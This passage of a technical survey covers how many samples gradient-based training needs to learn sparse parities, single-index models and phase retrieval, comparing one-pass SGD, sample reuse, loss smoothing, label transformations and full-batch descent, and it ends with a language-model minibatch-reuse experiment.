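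The same researchers had already shown in *The merged-staircase property* (2022) that leap 1 is necessary for learning with a number of samples proportional to d, and sufficient for all coefficients outside a set of measure zero. Their 2023 conjecture extends this to every leap L: for almost all coefficients, SGD on an ordinary fully connected network with squared loss needs about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1.

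Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result about leaps. The inputs are Gaussian instead of bits, the two layers train one after the other, and an extra projection keeps the first-layer weights bounded. For sums of nested products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, this modified SGD succeeds in about d^(L−1) steps. Correlational-query algorithms need at least about d^L operations when the inputs are bits. This matches d^(L−1) samples with d gradient entries each, but the lower bound does not apply directly to SGD on single samples. The G-alignment bound for noisy gradient descent also extends to these sums if the terms learned first serve as the baseline.

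An experiment with ordinary SGD fits the conjecture. A network of 300 neurons was trained on inputs of d = 100 bits. The label was the sum of x₁, the parity of the first 5 bits, the parity of the first 9 and the parity of the first 14, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in stages, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. Learning the 14-bit parity alone would need about d¹³ steps, or 10²⁶.

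### How the loss changes the queries

Leap complexity depends on training with the squared loss, whose gradients are correlational queries. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) studies what a learner can do with gradients of other losses. The learner can choose any model and request the derivative of the model's loss, with an error of up to τ.

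For functions of a few unknown coordinates, squared-loss gradients are provably exactly as strong as correlational queries, while gradients of the absolute loss |f(x) − y| or the hinge loss are as strong as general statistical queries. The derivative of the absolute loss depends only on whether the label lies above or below the model's output. By varying the output, a learner can find where the label lies, and combinations of these comparisons can reproduce any reasonable function of the label.

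Their example is

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

Each term has three bits, so the leap is 3, and correlational queries need on the order of d³ of them. The value of y depends on how many of the four bits are −1:

| Number of −1s among the four bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The average of y·x₁ is zero because the rare large values cancel the common small ones. Taking the sign of y gives all non-zero values equal weight, and the average of sign(y)·x₁ is −1/8, while the same average for an irrelevant bit is zero. When a model outputs about zero, as many networks do at the start of training, the gradient of the absolute loss therefore separates the four relevant bits from the others. With 50 inputs, 50 queries are enough, whereas the squared loss needs on the order of 125,000.

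Joshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a similar target, with random coefficients on the four terms and one fresh sample per step. They used inputs of d = 100, 300 and 500 bits. The number of steps needed to learn the target grew in proportion to d with the absolute loss, and faster with the squared loss. Adding |f(x) − y|³ to the squared loss also let the network learn in about d steps.

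Changing the loss does not help with a plain parity, because its label takes only two values. The absolute loss is also not always better in practice, since the result concerns how the number of queries grows with d. Reusing a batch can also let squared-loss training go beyond correlational queries.

Joshi and colleagues also compare learners that choose each query after seeing earlier answers, as in training over many steps, with learners that fix all their queries in advance, which is roughly what a single gradient step does. For the four-term staircase under the squared loss, the first kind needs about d queries and the second about d⁴. Under the absolute loss, both need only about d, because a suitable transformation of the staircase's label correlates with each of the four bits from the start.

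## A nonlinear function of one hidden direction

The unknown in a sparse parity is a set of bits, but with Gaussian inputs it can be a direction. In a single-index model, the label y depends on the input x only through its projection z = θ·x on a hidden unit vector θ. In the simplest case, y = f(z) for a known function f, and the learner has to find θ. The inputs have the same Gaussian distribution as for the teacher networks, so z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

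In principle, on the order of d samples are enough to determine θ, whatever f is. Fast algorithms often need a higher power of d, and ordinary training a higher power still. These powers depend on two numbers computed from f, its information exponent p and its generative exponent p*. For f(z) = z³ − 3z and d = 1,000, one-pass SGD needs about a million samples, ignoring constant factors. Taking two large enough steps on each sample reduces this to about a thousand. For f(z) = z²·exp(−z²), the second step does not reduce the number of samples needed.

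### The information exponent

Hermite polynomials do for Gaussian variables what parities do for random bits. The first four are

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a standard Gaussian z, the Hermite polynomials He_k(z) with k ≥ 1 are uncorrelated with each other, and He_k(z) has mean square k!. Every function of z with a finite mean square is a weighted sum of them and a constant. If u and v are the projections of a standard Gaussian vector x onto two unit vectors with inner product m, then the mean of He_k(u)·He_k(v) is k!·m^k, and He_j(u) and He_k(v) are uncorrelated when j ≠ k. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions typically has magnitude about 0.03, so the correlation between He₃(u) and He₃(v) has magnitude about 0.00003.

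The information exponent p is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which y correlates with He_k(z). It plays the same role here as the leap does for sums of parities. For f(z) = z³, the mean of y·z is 3, so p = 1. Subtracting 3z from f changes the mean of y·z to 3 − 3 = 0. The mean of y·He₂(z) is also 0 because the function is odd, and the mean of y·He₃(z) is 6, so z³ − 3z has p = 3.

For y = z²·exp(−z²), the correlations with odd Hermite polynomials are zero because the function is even. Multiplying the standard Gaussian density by exp(−z²) gives 1/√3 times a Gaussian density with variance 1/3, whose second, fourth and sixth moments are 1/3, 1/3 and 5/9. The mean of y·He₂ is therefore (1/3 − 1/3)/√3 = 0, and the mean of y·He₄ is (5/9 − 2 + 1)/√3 ≈ −0.26, so p = 4.

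### The generative exponent

A learner can transform the labels before measuring correlations, as with the sign function for the four-term sum in the previous section. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent p* as the smallest information exponent achievable by transforming the label. Equivalently, p* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which knowing the label can change the expected value of He_k(z).

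For z³ − 3z, squaring the label lowers the exponent to 2, since the mean of y²·He₂ is 36. Cubing it lowers the exponent to 1, since the mean of y³·z is 324. So p* = 1. A cruder transformation, keeping only samples with labels above 2, also works. Because z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)², a label exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. About 2.3 per cent of samples pass this filter, and their inputs average 2.37θ. In 1,000 dimensions, 44,000 samples leave about 1,000 after filtering. The average of their inputs has a random error of length about 1 and a correlation of about 0.92 with the hidden direction.

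A similar filter works for every polynomial, because very large labels come only from large values of |z|. If the filtered inputs mostly have z of the same sign, their mean along θ is non-zero. If both signs are equally common, as for an even polynomial, the mean of z² among these inputs is far above 1. Polynomials therefore have a generative exponent of at most 2, however high their information exponent.

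No such filter exists for z²·exp(−z²). Its labels lie between 0 and 1/e, about 0.37, and each label strictly between those values comes from four values of z, two close to zero and two further out. A label of 0.2, for example, comes from z = ±0.51 with probability 0.68 and from z = ±1.59 with probability 0.32. The mean of z² given this label is

0.68 × 0.26 + 0.32 × 2.54 ≈ 1,

exactly its value without the label. The same balance holds for every label, because the two possible values of z² have probabilities inversely proportional to their distances from 1. No transformation of y can therefore correlate with He₂. The fourth moment does change. It is about 2.1 when the label is 0.2, compared with 3 for all samples, and so p* = p = 4.

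When a label takes only two values, every transformation of it is linear, so p* equals p. The gap between them is infinite when y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The mean of y is zero for every z, so y correlates with no Hermite polynomial and p is infinite, but the mean of y² given z is z², so p* = 2. Damian and colleagues also prove that there are smooth functions with every possible generative exponent, and that adding independent Gaussian noise to the labels leaves p* unchanged.

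### Why one-pass SGD needs d^(p−1) samples

*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses SGD that takes one fresh sample per step and then rescales the weights w to length 1. The network is a single neuron f(w·x) with the correct function f. The inner product m = w·θ measures its progress towards the hidden direction θ. At a random start, m is about 1/√d in size, where d is the input dimension, or 0.032 for d = 1,000.

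Take f = (z³ − 3z)/√6, which has mean square 1. By the rotation property, the mean of y·f(w·x) is m³, so the average gradient pulls w towards θ with strength 3m², or 0.003 at the start. The pull from any single sample is random, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Over T steps, the average pull adds up in proportion to T and the random part in proportion to √T, so the average pull exceeds the random part only after about (4.6/0.003)² ≈ 2.3 million samples. Changing the step size does not reduce this number, because it multiplies both parts equally.

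In general, the average pull is proportional to m^(p−1), and the same comparison gives about d^(p−1) samples. The step size still has to be small enough that the accumulated random part doesn't overwhelm the starting value of m. In the example above, this limits the step size to about five millionths.

The pull strengthens as m grows. For p = 3, m obeys the same equation as the relevant weights in the simplified network for three-bit parities, so it stays small for most of the run and then rises quickly. Once m is no longer small, on the order of d more samples bring w close to θ.

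Ben Arous and colleagues proved that on the order of d samples are needed for p = 1, d log d for p = 2 and d^(p−1) for p ≥ 3. The upper bounds match these up to logarithmic factors and assume that m starts positive, as it does for half of all random starts. The lower bound for p ≥ 3 was proved only for step sizes small enough to keep the accumulated noise under control. Barzilai and Shamir have since used a different method to prove lower bounds for unmodified SGD, which a later section covers.

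Ben Arous and colleagues ran experiments with input dimension d = 3,000. From random starts, runs used 300,000 samples for z², which has p = 2, and 90 million, or 10d², for z³ − 3z. Nearly all of the 90 million went into the initial search. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged rapidly for both functions, using at most 1.5 million samples. The search takes much longer for z³ − 3z than for z³, although the two functions look similar.

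### Smoothing the loss

A gap remains between the d^(p−1) samples that one-pass SGD needs and the limit for correlational queries. Two randomly chosen targets from the same family have a correlation of about m^p, or d^(−p/2). As with parities, the oracle can answer zero to nearly every query unless its tolerance is very small. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) prove in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that a correlational learner with polynomially many queries needs a tolerance of about d^(−p/4), up to logarithms. With the usual conversion from tolerance to sample size, this means d^(p/2) samples. For p = 3 and 1,000 inputs, that is about 32,000 samples, compared with a million for one-pass SGD.

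They also reach this number with a modified form of SGD, which at each step replaces the loss at w with its average over many other weight vectors. Each of these is w plus a random perpendicular vector of length λ, rescaled. The length λ can be as large as d^(1/4), which is 5.6 for 1,000 inputs, and at that size the points in the average are almost perpendicular to w.

The averaging weakens the pull towards θ, but it weakens the noise in a single-sample gradient even more, as long as m is below λ/√d. For p = 3 and the largest λ, the ratio of squared pull to squared noise at the start rises by a factor of about d. The number of samples falls from d^(p−1) to

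d^(p−1)·λ^(4−2p),

which is d^(p/2) at λ = d^(1/4). Reaching a final error of ε takes another d/ε samples.

In experiments with Hermite polynomials of degree p = 3, 4 and 5, on inputs of dimension d from 256 to 8,192, the number of samples needed grew roughly as d^(p/2). Damian and colleagues conjecture that the noise in ordinary minibatch SGD can have the same smoothing effect if the step size and batch size are well tuned.

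### General queries and the minimum in principle

For general statistical queries, p* takes the place of p. A general query can depend on the label in any way, so we must compare the full distributions of (x, y) for two hidden directions, not just the two targets. The difference from a distribution with uninformative labels has a leading term proportional to m^p* instead of m^p. Damian and colleagues (2024) use this to show that polynomially many queries need an accuracy corresponding to at least d^(p*/2) samples.

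They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only this many, or about d if p* is 1 or 2. It first replaces each label y by T(y), the mean of He_p*(z) given y. For p* = 4, it then averages the matrix

T(y)·[(|x|² − d − 4)·xxᵀ − (|x|² − d − 2)·I]

over half of the samples, where I is the identity matrix. The expected value of this matrix is a positive multiple of θθᵀ, so its leading eigenvector points roughly along θ. The factor |x|² − d is typically of size √(2d), which raises the noise enough that the method needs d² samples instead of d. A few further rounds on fresh samples then sharpen the estimate. If f is unknown, a random polynomial of the label can usually replace T, at the cost of a larger constant.

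With unlimited computation, about d samples are enough for any p*. A learner can try every direction on a fine grid and keep the one that fits best. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is proportional to d because the grid grows exponentially with d. However, with d = 1,000 and a spacing of 0.1, the grid has around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points, far too many to search.

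For p* above 2, there is therefore a gap between d samples and the lower bound of d^(p*/2) for fast algorithms. That bound has been proved only for statistical-query algorithms. It would extend to every polynomial-time algorithm under the conjecture that if any fast algorithm can detect hidden structure in a noisy problem, so can a polynomial of roughly logarithmic degree in the data. The noise matters because lattice methods can beat the statistical-query bound for some periodic functions when the labels are exact.

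### A second step on the same sample

A network trained with the squared loss makes only correlational queries if it sees each sample once, but taking two gradient steps on the same sample removes this restriction. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that a single repetition is enough to overcome the limit that the information exponent sets on one-pass SGD, even when one-pass SGD has more data. Later that year, Lee and others, and Arnaboldi and others, worked out the number of samples needed.

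The algebra is short. Train one neuron σ(w·x) on the correlation loss −y·σ(w·x), and write s = w·x. Leave out the rescaling of w. The first step, with learning rate η, gives

w′ = w + η·y·σ′(s)·x.

On the same sample, the neuron's input is now

w′·x = s + η|x|²·y·σ′(s) ≈ s + ηd·y·σ′(s),

because |x|² is close to d. The label has entered the neuron's input. The second step moves the weights along x by an amount proportional to y·σ′(w′·x), and a Taylor expansion turns this into

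y·σ′(s) + ηd·y²·σ′(s)σ″(s) + ½(ηd)²·y³·σ′(s)²σ‴(s) + …

The gradient now contains y², y³ and higher powers, as if the learner had transformed the labels. For z³ − 3z, y has information exponent 3, y² has 2 and y³ has 1.

If the second step uses a fresh sample x₂, the change in the neuron's input is proportional to x·x₂ instead of |x|². In 1,000 dimensions, x·x₂ is a random number of size about 32, while |x|² is about 1,000. The change does not depend on the new label, so the second gradient is still linear in that label and remains correlational.

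*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) cites a lemma of Lee and others that, under a mild condition on the labels, some power of the label y attains the generative exponent p*. The activation function σ must be a polynomial of at least that degree for the required power of y to appear. With a suitable activation and learning rates, taking two gradient steps per sample learns the target from about d^(p* − 1) samples, or about d if p* is 1 or 2. Every polynomial target can therefore be learned with a number of samples nearly linear in d.

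Even functions are harder to learn than the others. If f is even, z and −z produce the same label, so no power of the label correlates with z. The pull towards θ is then at most proportional to m, and a network that starts near m = 0 needs more than a fixed small number of steps to amplify its tiny chance alignment. For z²·exp(−z²), every power of the label has an exponent of at least 4, so the count stays at d³, as in one-pass SGD.

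### How large the first step must be

The new terms carry factors of ηd, so they matter only if η is large enough. For z³ − 3z, up to constants, the ordinary term has strength about m² and the y² term about ηd·m. At a random start m is about 1/√d, so the y² term dominates once ηd exceeds 1/√d, or equivalently once η exceeds d^(−3/2).

Tsiolis and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a broad class of algorithms. If p_i is the information exponent of y^i, two-step SGD needs about

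min over i of (ηd)^(−2(i−1))·d^(max(p_i − 1, 1))

samples, up to logarithms, and this number is both necessary and sufficient. The learning rate of the second step can then take its best allowed value. The first rate η can be at most about 1/d, since otherwise the update becomes too large for the analysis. For z³ − 3z the formula reduces to the smaller of d² and d/(ηd)². With 1,000 inputs, it gives:

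| Learning rate η of the first step | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.0003 | 11,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 0.00003 or less | 1 million |

Below the threshold, the second step gives no improvement over one-pass SGD. This may explain why the best proven upper bounds for gradient flow still depend on p, even though gradient flow reuses every sample continuously. (Gradient flow is the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.) The theorem covers only methods that take a fixed number of steps on each sample and then discard it. Many passes over a fixed data set can behave differently, as in phase retrieval.

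Tsiolis and colleagues also obtain a y² term without moving the first-layer weights twice. For each sample, their method first updates the neuron's output weight from 1 to 1 + η·y·σ(s), and then uses the new value when it updates w. The second gradient is

y·σ′(s) + η·y²·σ(s)σ′(s).

Here η takes the role that ηd had before. For z³ − 3z the threshold is d^(−1/2), or about 0.03 for 1,000 inputs, and the method needs about d samples when η is near 1. In a simulation with 50 inputs and a single neuron, the number of samples needed was constant for small η and then fell roughly as 1/η² as η increased, as the theorem predicts. Updating a deeper network one layer at a time, starting from the output, can produce higher powers of y, but the proof then needs conditions that are hard to check.

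Several small changes to training remove the dependence on p by making the update a nonlinear function of the label. These include reusing a sample, updating the two layers in turn, and changing the loss (as in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues).

### Two full-batch steps on a wide network

Most of these analyses use networks with far fewer neurons than input dimensions. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) study networks where the number of neurons N, the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. They compare the effects of one and two full-batch gradient steps on the first layer.

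The first step changes all neurons' weights essentially along one vector, β, the batch average of y·x. This vector contains information about θ only if p = 1. For a sample from this batch, β·x includes the sample's own contribution, y|x|²/n, or about (d/n)·y, whereas a fresh sample has no such contribution. Moniri and Hassani prove that with fresh data the second step still finds no direction with an information exponent above 1, but with reused data it can find one.

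The step sizes must again be large. If the two steps have sizes N^a and N^b, with a and b between 0 and ½, the second step adds b/(½ − a) new directions, rounded down, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation function. For z³ − 3z with exact labels, the second of these directions is the first to align with θ, because its alignment comes from the correlation of y³ with z.

A simulation with a tanh activation used 20,000 neurons and 40,000 samples with 14,000 input dimensions each. It set a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, which gives exactly two new directions. One of the leading directions of the weight matrix aligned with θ after two steps on the same data, but none did after two steps on separate data. One-pass SGD would need about d² = 196 million samples to achieve this alignment, thousands of times as many as the simulation used. The alignment is only partial, and the theory allows only step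 sizes below √N.

### Reaching d^(p*/2) with a network

Reusing samples removes the dependence on p, but when p* is above 2 it leaves a gap between d^(p* − 1) and the smaller d^(p*/2). The gap arises because the pull towards θ is weak at a random start. Even with well-transformed labels, the squared pull from one sample is about d^(1−p*), and the squared length of its gradient is about d, so the ratio is d^(−p*). Averaging n samples multiplies this ratio by n. For a single step to exceed the squared alignment of a random vector, 1/d, n must be at least d^(p* − 1).

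Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, close this gap for two-layer networks by combining the two remedies. Their update rule transforms the labels, for example by reusing batches or changing the loss, and evaluates gradients at randomly perturbed weights, which has the same effect as smoothing. They prove that the weights converge to θ in polynomial time with about max(d, d^(p*/2)) samples, without knowledge of f. This is the first gradient-based method for networks to match the statistical-query bound for every p*.

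Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on z²·exp(−z²). The number of samples needed to reach a given alignment grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts for p* = 4. If θ has only k non-zero coordinates, with k much smaller than √d, a variant of the perturbation needs only about k^p* samples. For k = 10 and p* = 4, that is on the order of 10,000 samples, whatever the input dimension. Because the algorithm was designed to meet the bound, the result shows what gradients and a two-layer network can achieve together, but it does not imply that ordinary training does as well.

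### Samples and steps for 1,000 inputs

The table lists the values of these rates for both example functions at d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms. The constants can be large, as in the SGD example (2.3 million samples) and the filter example (44,000).

| Method | Samples for z³ − 3z (p = 3, p* = 1) | Samples for z²·exp(−z²) (p = p* = 4) | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over all directions | 1,000 | 1,000 | none, but exponentially many candidates |
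| Matrix or vector averages of transformed labels (Damian and colleagues, 2024) | 1,000 | 1 million | none |
| Two-layer network with transformed labels and perturbed weights (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1 million | polynomial in d |
| SGD on a smoothed loss (Damian and colleagues, 2023) | 32,000 | 1 million | one per sample |
| Two steps per sample, η near 1/d | 1,000 | 1 billion | two per sample |
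| Two steps per sample, very small η | 1 million | 1 billion | two per sample |
| One-pass SGD | 1 million | 1 billion | one per sample |

For z³ − 3z, transforming the labels is enough to reach the minimum number of samples, which is of order d. For z²·exp(−z²), the labels need no transformation, and smoothing alone reduces the number of samples to a million. Using fewer than that probably takes far more computation. When p* = 4, polynomials of degree D in the data, which take about d^D time to compute, need at least d²/D samples. Damian and colleagues believe that this bound is tight. If so, halving the number of samples requires squaring the running time.

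## Phase retrieval in one pass or many

Taking two gradient steps on each sample cuts the number of samples needed to learn z³ − 3z from about d² to about d, but it doesn't help with even targets. The best-studied even target is the square. Learning it is called phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a hidden direction θ from labels y = (θ·x)². The problem arises in X-ray crystallography, microscopy and astronomy, where detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Since θ and −θ produce the same labels, a learner can recover θ only up to its sign.

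The information exponent and the generative exponent of z² are both 2, so one-pass SGD needs about d log d samples instead of the minimum of order d. Transforming the labels cannot remove the extra factor of log d, so phase retrieval shows what many passes over the data can add beyond label transformations.

### How few samples are enough

*Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2017) shows that, for large d, no method does noticeably better than a random guess with fewer than d/2 samples. With more than d/2, the leading eigenvector of a weighted average of the matrices xxᵀ correlates with θ. Near d/2 samples, the best weight for a sample is 1 − 1/y, so a label of 0.1 gets weight −9 and a label of 10 gets weight 0.9. A small label means that x is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the negative weight pushes the estimate away from x.

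An iterative method can reach the same limit from a random start. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) analysed a procedure that uses all the samples in every round and subtracts a correction for having used them before. When n/d is above 1/2, its estimate becomes partially aligned with θ in about log d rounds. Above roughly 1.13, it gets as close to θ as desired. Early on, each round multiplies the alignment by about √(2n/d). With 1,000 samples and 1,000 input dimensions, that factor is 1.41, so about ten rounds raise the alignment from a typical starting value of 0.03 to order 1.

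### Why one pass needs d log d samples

Take a single neuron (w·x)² with weights of length 1, train it on the correlation loss, and rescale w after every step. While the alignment m = w·θ is small, a step of size η on a fresh sample multiplies it on average by about

1 + 4η − 6η²d.

The term 4η is the pull towards θ. The last term appears because a single-sample gradient has a squared length of about 12d and is mostly perpendicular to w, so rescaling w after the step shrinks m. With the best step size, 1/(3d), m grows by a fraction 2/(3d) per sample.

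At that rate, m doubles every 1.04d samples. With 1,000 inputs, m must double five times to grow from 0.03 to order 1, which takes about 5,200 samples. With a million inputs, it must double ten times, which takes about ten million samples. The log d factor in d log d comes from the number of doublings, each of which takes about d new samples.

The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues holds for step sizes up to order 1/d, and their proof that SGD succeeds requires another factor of log d. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval* (Tan and Vershynin, 2019) removes that factor when the labels are the absolute values |θ·x|, from any starting point, including one exactly perpendicular to θ. No one has ruled out that some unusual schedule of batch and step sizes does better.

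### A few samples that dominate the matrix

Full-batch gradient descent could in principle use the same thousand or so samples for all five doublings. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) listed as an open question whether gradient descent from a random start can solve phase retrieval with order d samples. Earlier proofs required extra logarithmic factors.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, first show that reuse alone does not help. For the neuron (w·x)² and the correlation loss, the full-batch gradient is −Aw, with

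A = (2/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

Gradient flow on the unit sphere therefore keeps multiplying w by a fixed matrix A, so w converges to the leading eigenvector of A. With unlimited data, that eigenvector is θ, because A has eigenvalue 6 along θ and 2 in every perpendicular direction.

With limited data, a single sample can outweigh θ. Among 3,000 samples, the largest label is typically about 12.9. With 1,000 inputs, |x|² is close to 1,000, so this one sample gives the matrix an eigenvalue of about

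2 × 12.9 × 1,000/3,000 ≈ 8.6

in the direction of its own input. That is larger than 6, and the input has a correlation of only 0.11 with θ. With a million inputs and three million samples, the ratio n/d is the same, but the largest label is about 26, the false eigenvalue is about 17, and the correlation is 0.005. The largest label grows like 2 log n, so the false eigenvalue stays below 6 only if n is at least of order d log d.

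One-pass SGD uses such a sample once, whereas full-batch training amplifies its direction throughout the run. Kovačević and colleagues prove that if n grows more slowly than d log d, the flow's final overlap with θ tends to zero. In their simulations, the ratio n/d needed for a given overlap rose in proportion to log d.

### Capping the square

The remedy is to replace z² with min(z², M) for some constant M. The cap applies to both the neuron and the labels, and a learner who receives uncapped squares can cap them without knowing θ. With M = 8, the cap changes about one label in 200.

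Capping the labels limits how much one sample can contribute. At M = 8 and n = 10d, no single sample can produce an eigenvalue above about 1.6, whatever the dimension. If n/d is a large enough constant, the leading eigenvalue stays near 6, the second stays near 2, and the leading eigenvector points close to θ. Mondelli and Montanari recount the same effect in earlier work on spectral methods, where the proven sample requirement fell from d log³ d to d log d, and then to order d once the method discarded the largest measurements.

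With a capped neuron, the matrix changes during training, because samples on which the neuron exceeds the cap have zero gradient. Kovačević and colleagues show that the gap between the two leading eigenvalues survives for every w at once. The loss keeps falling along the flow, so w must settle at an eigenvector of its current matrix. All eigenvectors except the leading one are unstable, and a random start avoids them with probability 1. The final overlap is at least

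1 − C·(e^(−M/2) + (d/n)^(1/5))

for some constant C, with probability close to 1 when d is large.

The capped function still has information exponent 2, so one-pass SGD needs order d log d samples to learn it. This is the actual separation between the two ways of training, because both use the same loss, neuron and weight constraint. Simulations with M = 8 agree with this result, since the overlap at a given n/d hardly changed with d. But the proof doesn't bound the training time, and the overlap approaches 1 only as M and n/d grow.

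### Exact recovery in about log d steps

A second theorem by Kovačević and colleagues does bound the training time, but for a different loss, the squared loss. It uses gradient steps without rescaling and starting weights of length d^(−15). While the weights are tiny, the neuron's output is negligible and the cap has no effect on it, so each step multiplies w by roughly I + ηA. The component along θ grows by a factor of about 1 + 6η per step and the others by about 1 + 2η. After order (log d)/η steps, w points close to θ and has a length comparable to 1. The distance from w to θ (or −θ) then shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the error tends to zero without any more samples. The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times M⁴d and η to be at most a constant times 1/M².

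The simulations used M = 8, n = 10d, η = 0.1/M² and starting weights of length 1/d². The number of steps grew in proportion to log d. For d = 1,000, the growth rates above imply that w aligns with θ after roughly 560 steps but reaches a length near 1 only after about 1,850. If w started at a length of d^(−15), reaching a length near 1 would take about 11,500 steps.

### Samples against steps

The table compares orders of growth, omitting constants. The last column counts single-sample gradients, which total n times T for full-batch training.

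| Method | Loss | Samples n | Steps T | Single-sample gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD, plain or capped square | correlation | d log d | d log d | d log d |
| Full-batch gradient flow, plain square | correlation | at least d log d | continuous time | not defined |
| Full-batch gradient flow, capped square | correlation | d | continuous time, no bound proved | not defined |
| Full-batch gradient descent, capped square, tiny start | squared | d | log d | d log d |

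The total number of gradients is of order d log d in both rows where it is defined. Full-batch training reuses the same samples for each doubling instead of drawing fresh ones, which saves a factor of log d in data but no computation. It also has to store all n samples, whereas one-pass SGD stores only the current weights.

The lower bound for one-pass SGD and the bound of log d steps are for different losses. The first is for weights of length 1, and the second is for unconstrained weights under the squared loss. No theorem yet proves both bounds in one setting.

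Constant factors also favour one-pass SGD at ordinary sizes. With d = 1,000 inputs, the full-batch simulation settings imply about 18.5 million single-sample gradients, compared with an estimated 5,200 for one pass. Most of the excess comes from the small step size and tiny starting weights. The proof's sample requirement contains M⁴, which is 4,096 for M = 8, while log d is only 14 for a million inputs. The proof is probably very loose, since the simulations worked with n = 10d, but a saving of log d is small enough for constants to matter more.

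Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, instead derive the exact ratio n/d above which gradient descent on a class of two-layer networks finds the hidden directions. Gradient descent first learns directions along which the loss has a large gradient, and later follows directions in which the loss curves downwards. The threshold is the ratio at which the loss's curvature matrix after the first phase changes suddenly.

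### Label noise

All of these labels are exact. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, add Gaussian noise ξ of variance 1 to an even function σ of the projection:

y = √λ·σ(θ·x) + ξ.

A small λ means heavy noise. The noise sensitivity exponent β is the lowest power of σ(z) that correlates with z² − 1. For σ(z) = z², the mean of z²(z² − 1) is 2, so β = 1. Capping z² at 8 lowers the mean to about 1.9, so β is still 1. The Hermite polynomial He₄ has β = 2, because it is uncorrelated with z² − 1 but its square is not. For σ(z) = z²·exp(−z²), no power of the function correlates with z² − 1, so β is infinite.

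They prove that, as λ shrinks, the best message-passing method needs samples in proportion to d/λ^β, while order d/λ samples are enough with unlimited computation. Under heavy noise, the part of the label that reflects σ^β has strength of order λ^(β/2), and the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of that strength. Making λ ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many samples for phase retrieval but a hundred times as many for He₄. In phase retrieval, noise widens the gap between fast methods and exhaustive search by at most a constant factor.

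The underlying formula for message passing gives the threshold as

n/d = 1/E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

For noiseless squares, the label determines z², so the expectation is 2 and the formula gives the limit of 1/2. The theorem takes d to infinity at a fixed ratio n/d and assumes an algorithm adapted to σ and the noise level, so it does not cover gradient training. Kovačević and colleagues' theorems assume exact labels, so how noise affects the benefit of many passes is still open.

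### Reusing mini-batches in a language model

Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, measured the tradeoff between steps and data on real text. He trained a Transformer with 49 million weights to predict text from web pages, in batches of 32, 128 or 512 passages of 1,024 tokens (word pieces). One version drew a new batch at every step, while the other took four consecutive steps on each batch. He chose the learning rate from four values for each version and batch size, and preregistered the main analysis. He counted the steps and new tokens that each version needed to reach a fixed loss on held-out text.

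The table gives the results of his replication, which used eight new random seeds and checked the loss more often than the original runs. The last column comes from a further experiment on a fixed set of 25 million tokens, where he compared taking four steps in a row on each batch with making four ordinary passes over the whole set, using the same number of steps.

| Batch size | Steps, reuse ÷ new batches | New tokens, reuse ÷ new batches | Extra final loss of immediate reuse over four passes |
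|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.64 | 1.41 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.88 | 0.22 | none detectable |

At batch size 32, immediate reuse took more steps and more data. At 512, it reached the target with about a fifth of the data and apparently fewer steps. The reduction in steps may come from the learning-rate schedule, however, because the baseline reached its target after its learning rate had fallen to between a quarter and a half of the peak, while the version with reuse was still near its peak. When Fischetti put both on the same schedule, the step ratio was 1.04, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.98 to 1.09. Reuse then took about as many steps as the baseline and a quarter of the data.

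The four separate passes are closer to full-batch training. Their final loss was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than in runs that took the same number of steps on 100 million new tokens. The comparison slightly favours repetition, because the four-pass runs had the better of two learning rates while the new-data runs used only one. It still suggests that most of the benefit came from the number of steps and not from new data.

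These results fit the idea that repeated steps can replace samples, but they do not test the theorems. The model learns from text, which has no single hidden direction to recover, the optimiser is a version of Adam, and every experiment that reused samples used each one four times. The number of passes phase retrieval needs grows with log d, and Fischetti never varied the input dimension. He leaves linking the theory of repetition to his measurements for future work.

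## A sine wave along a hidden direction, and lower bounds for plain SGD

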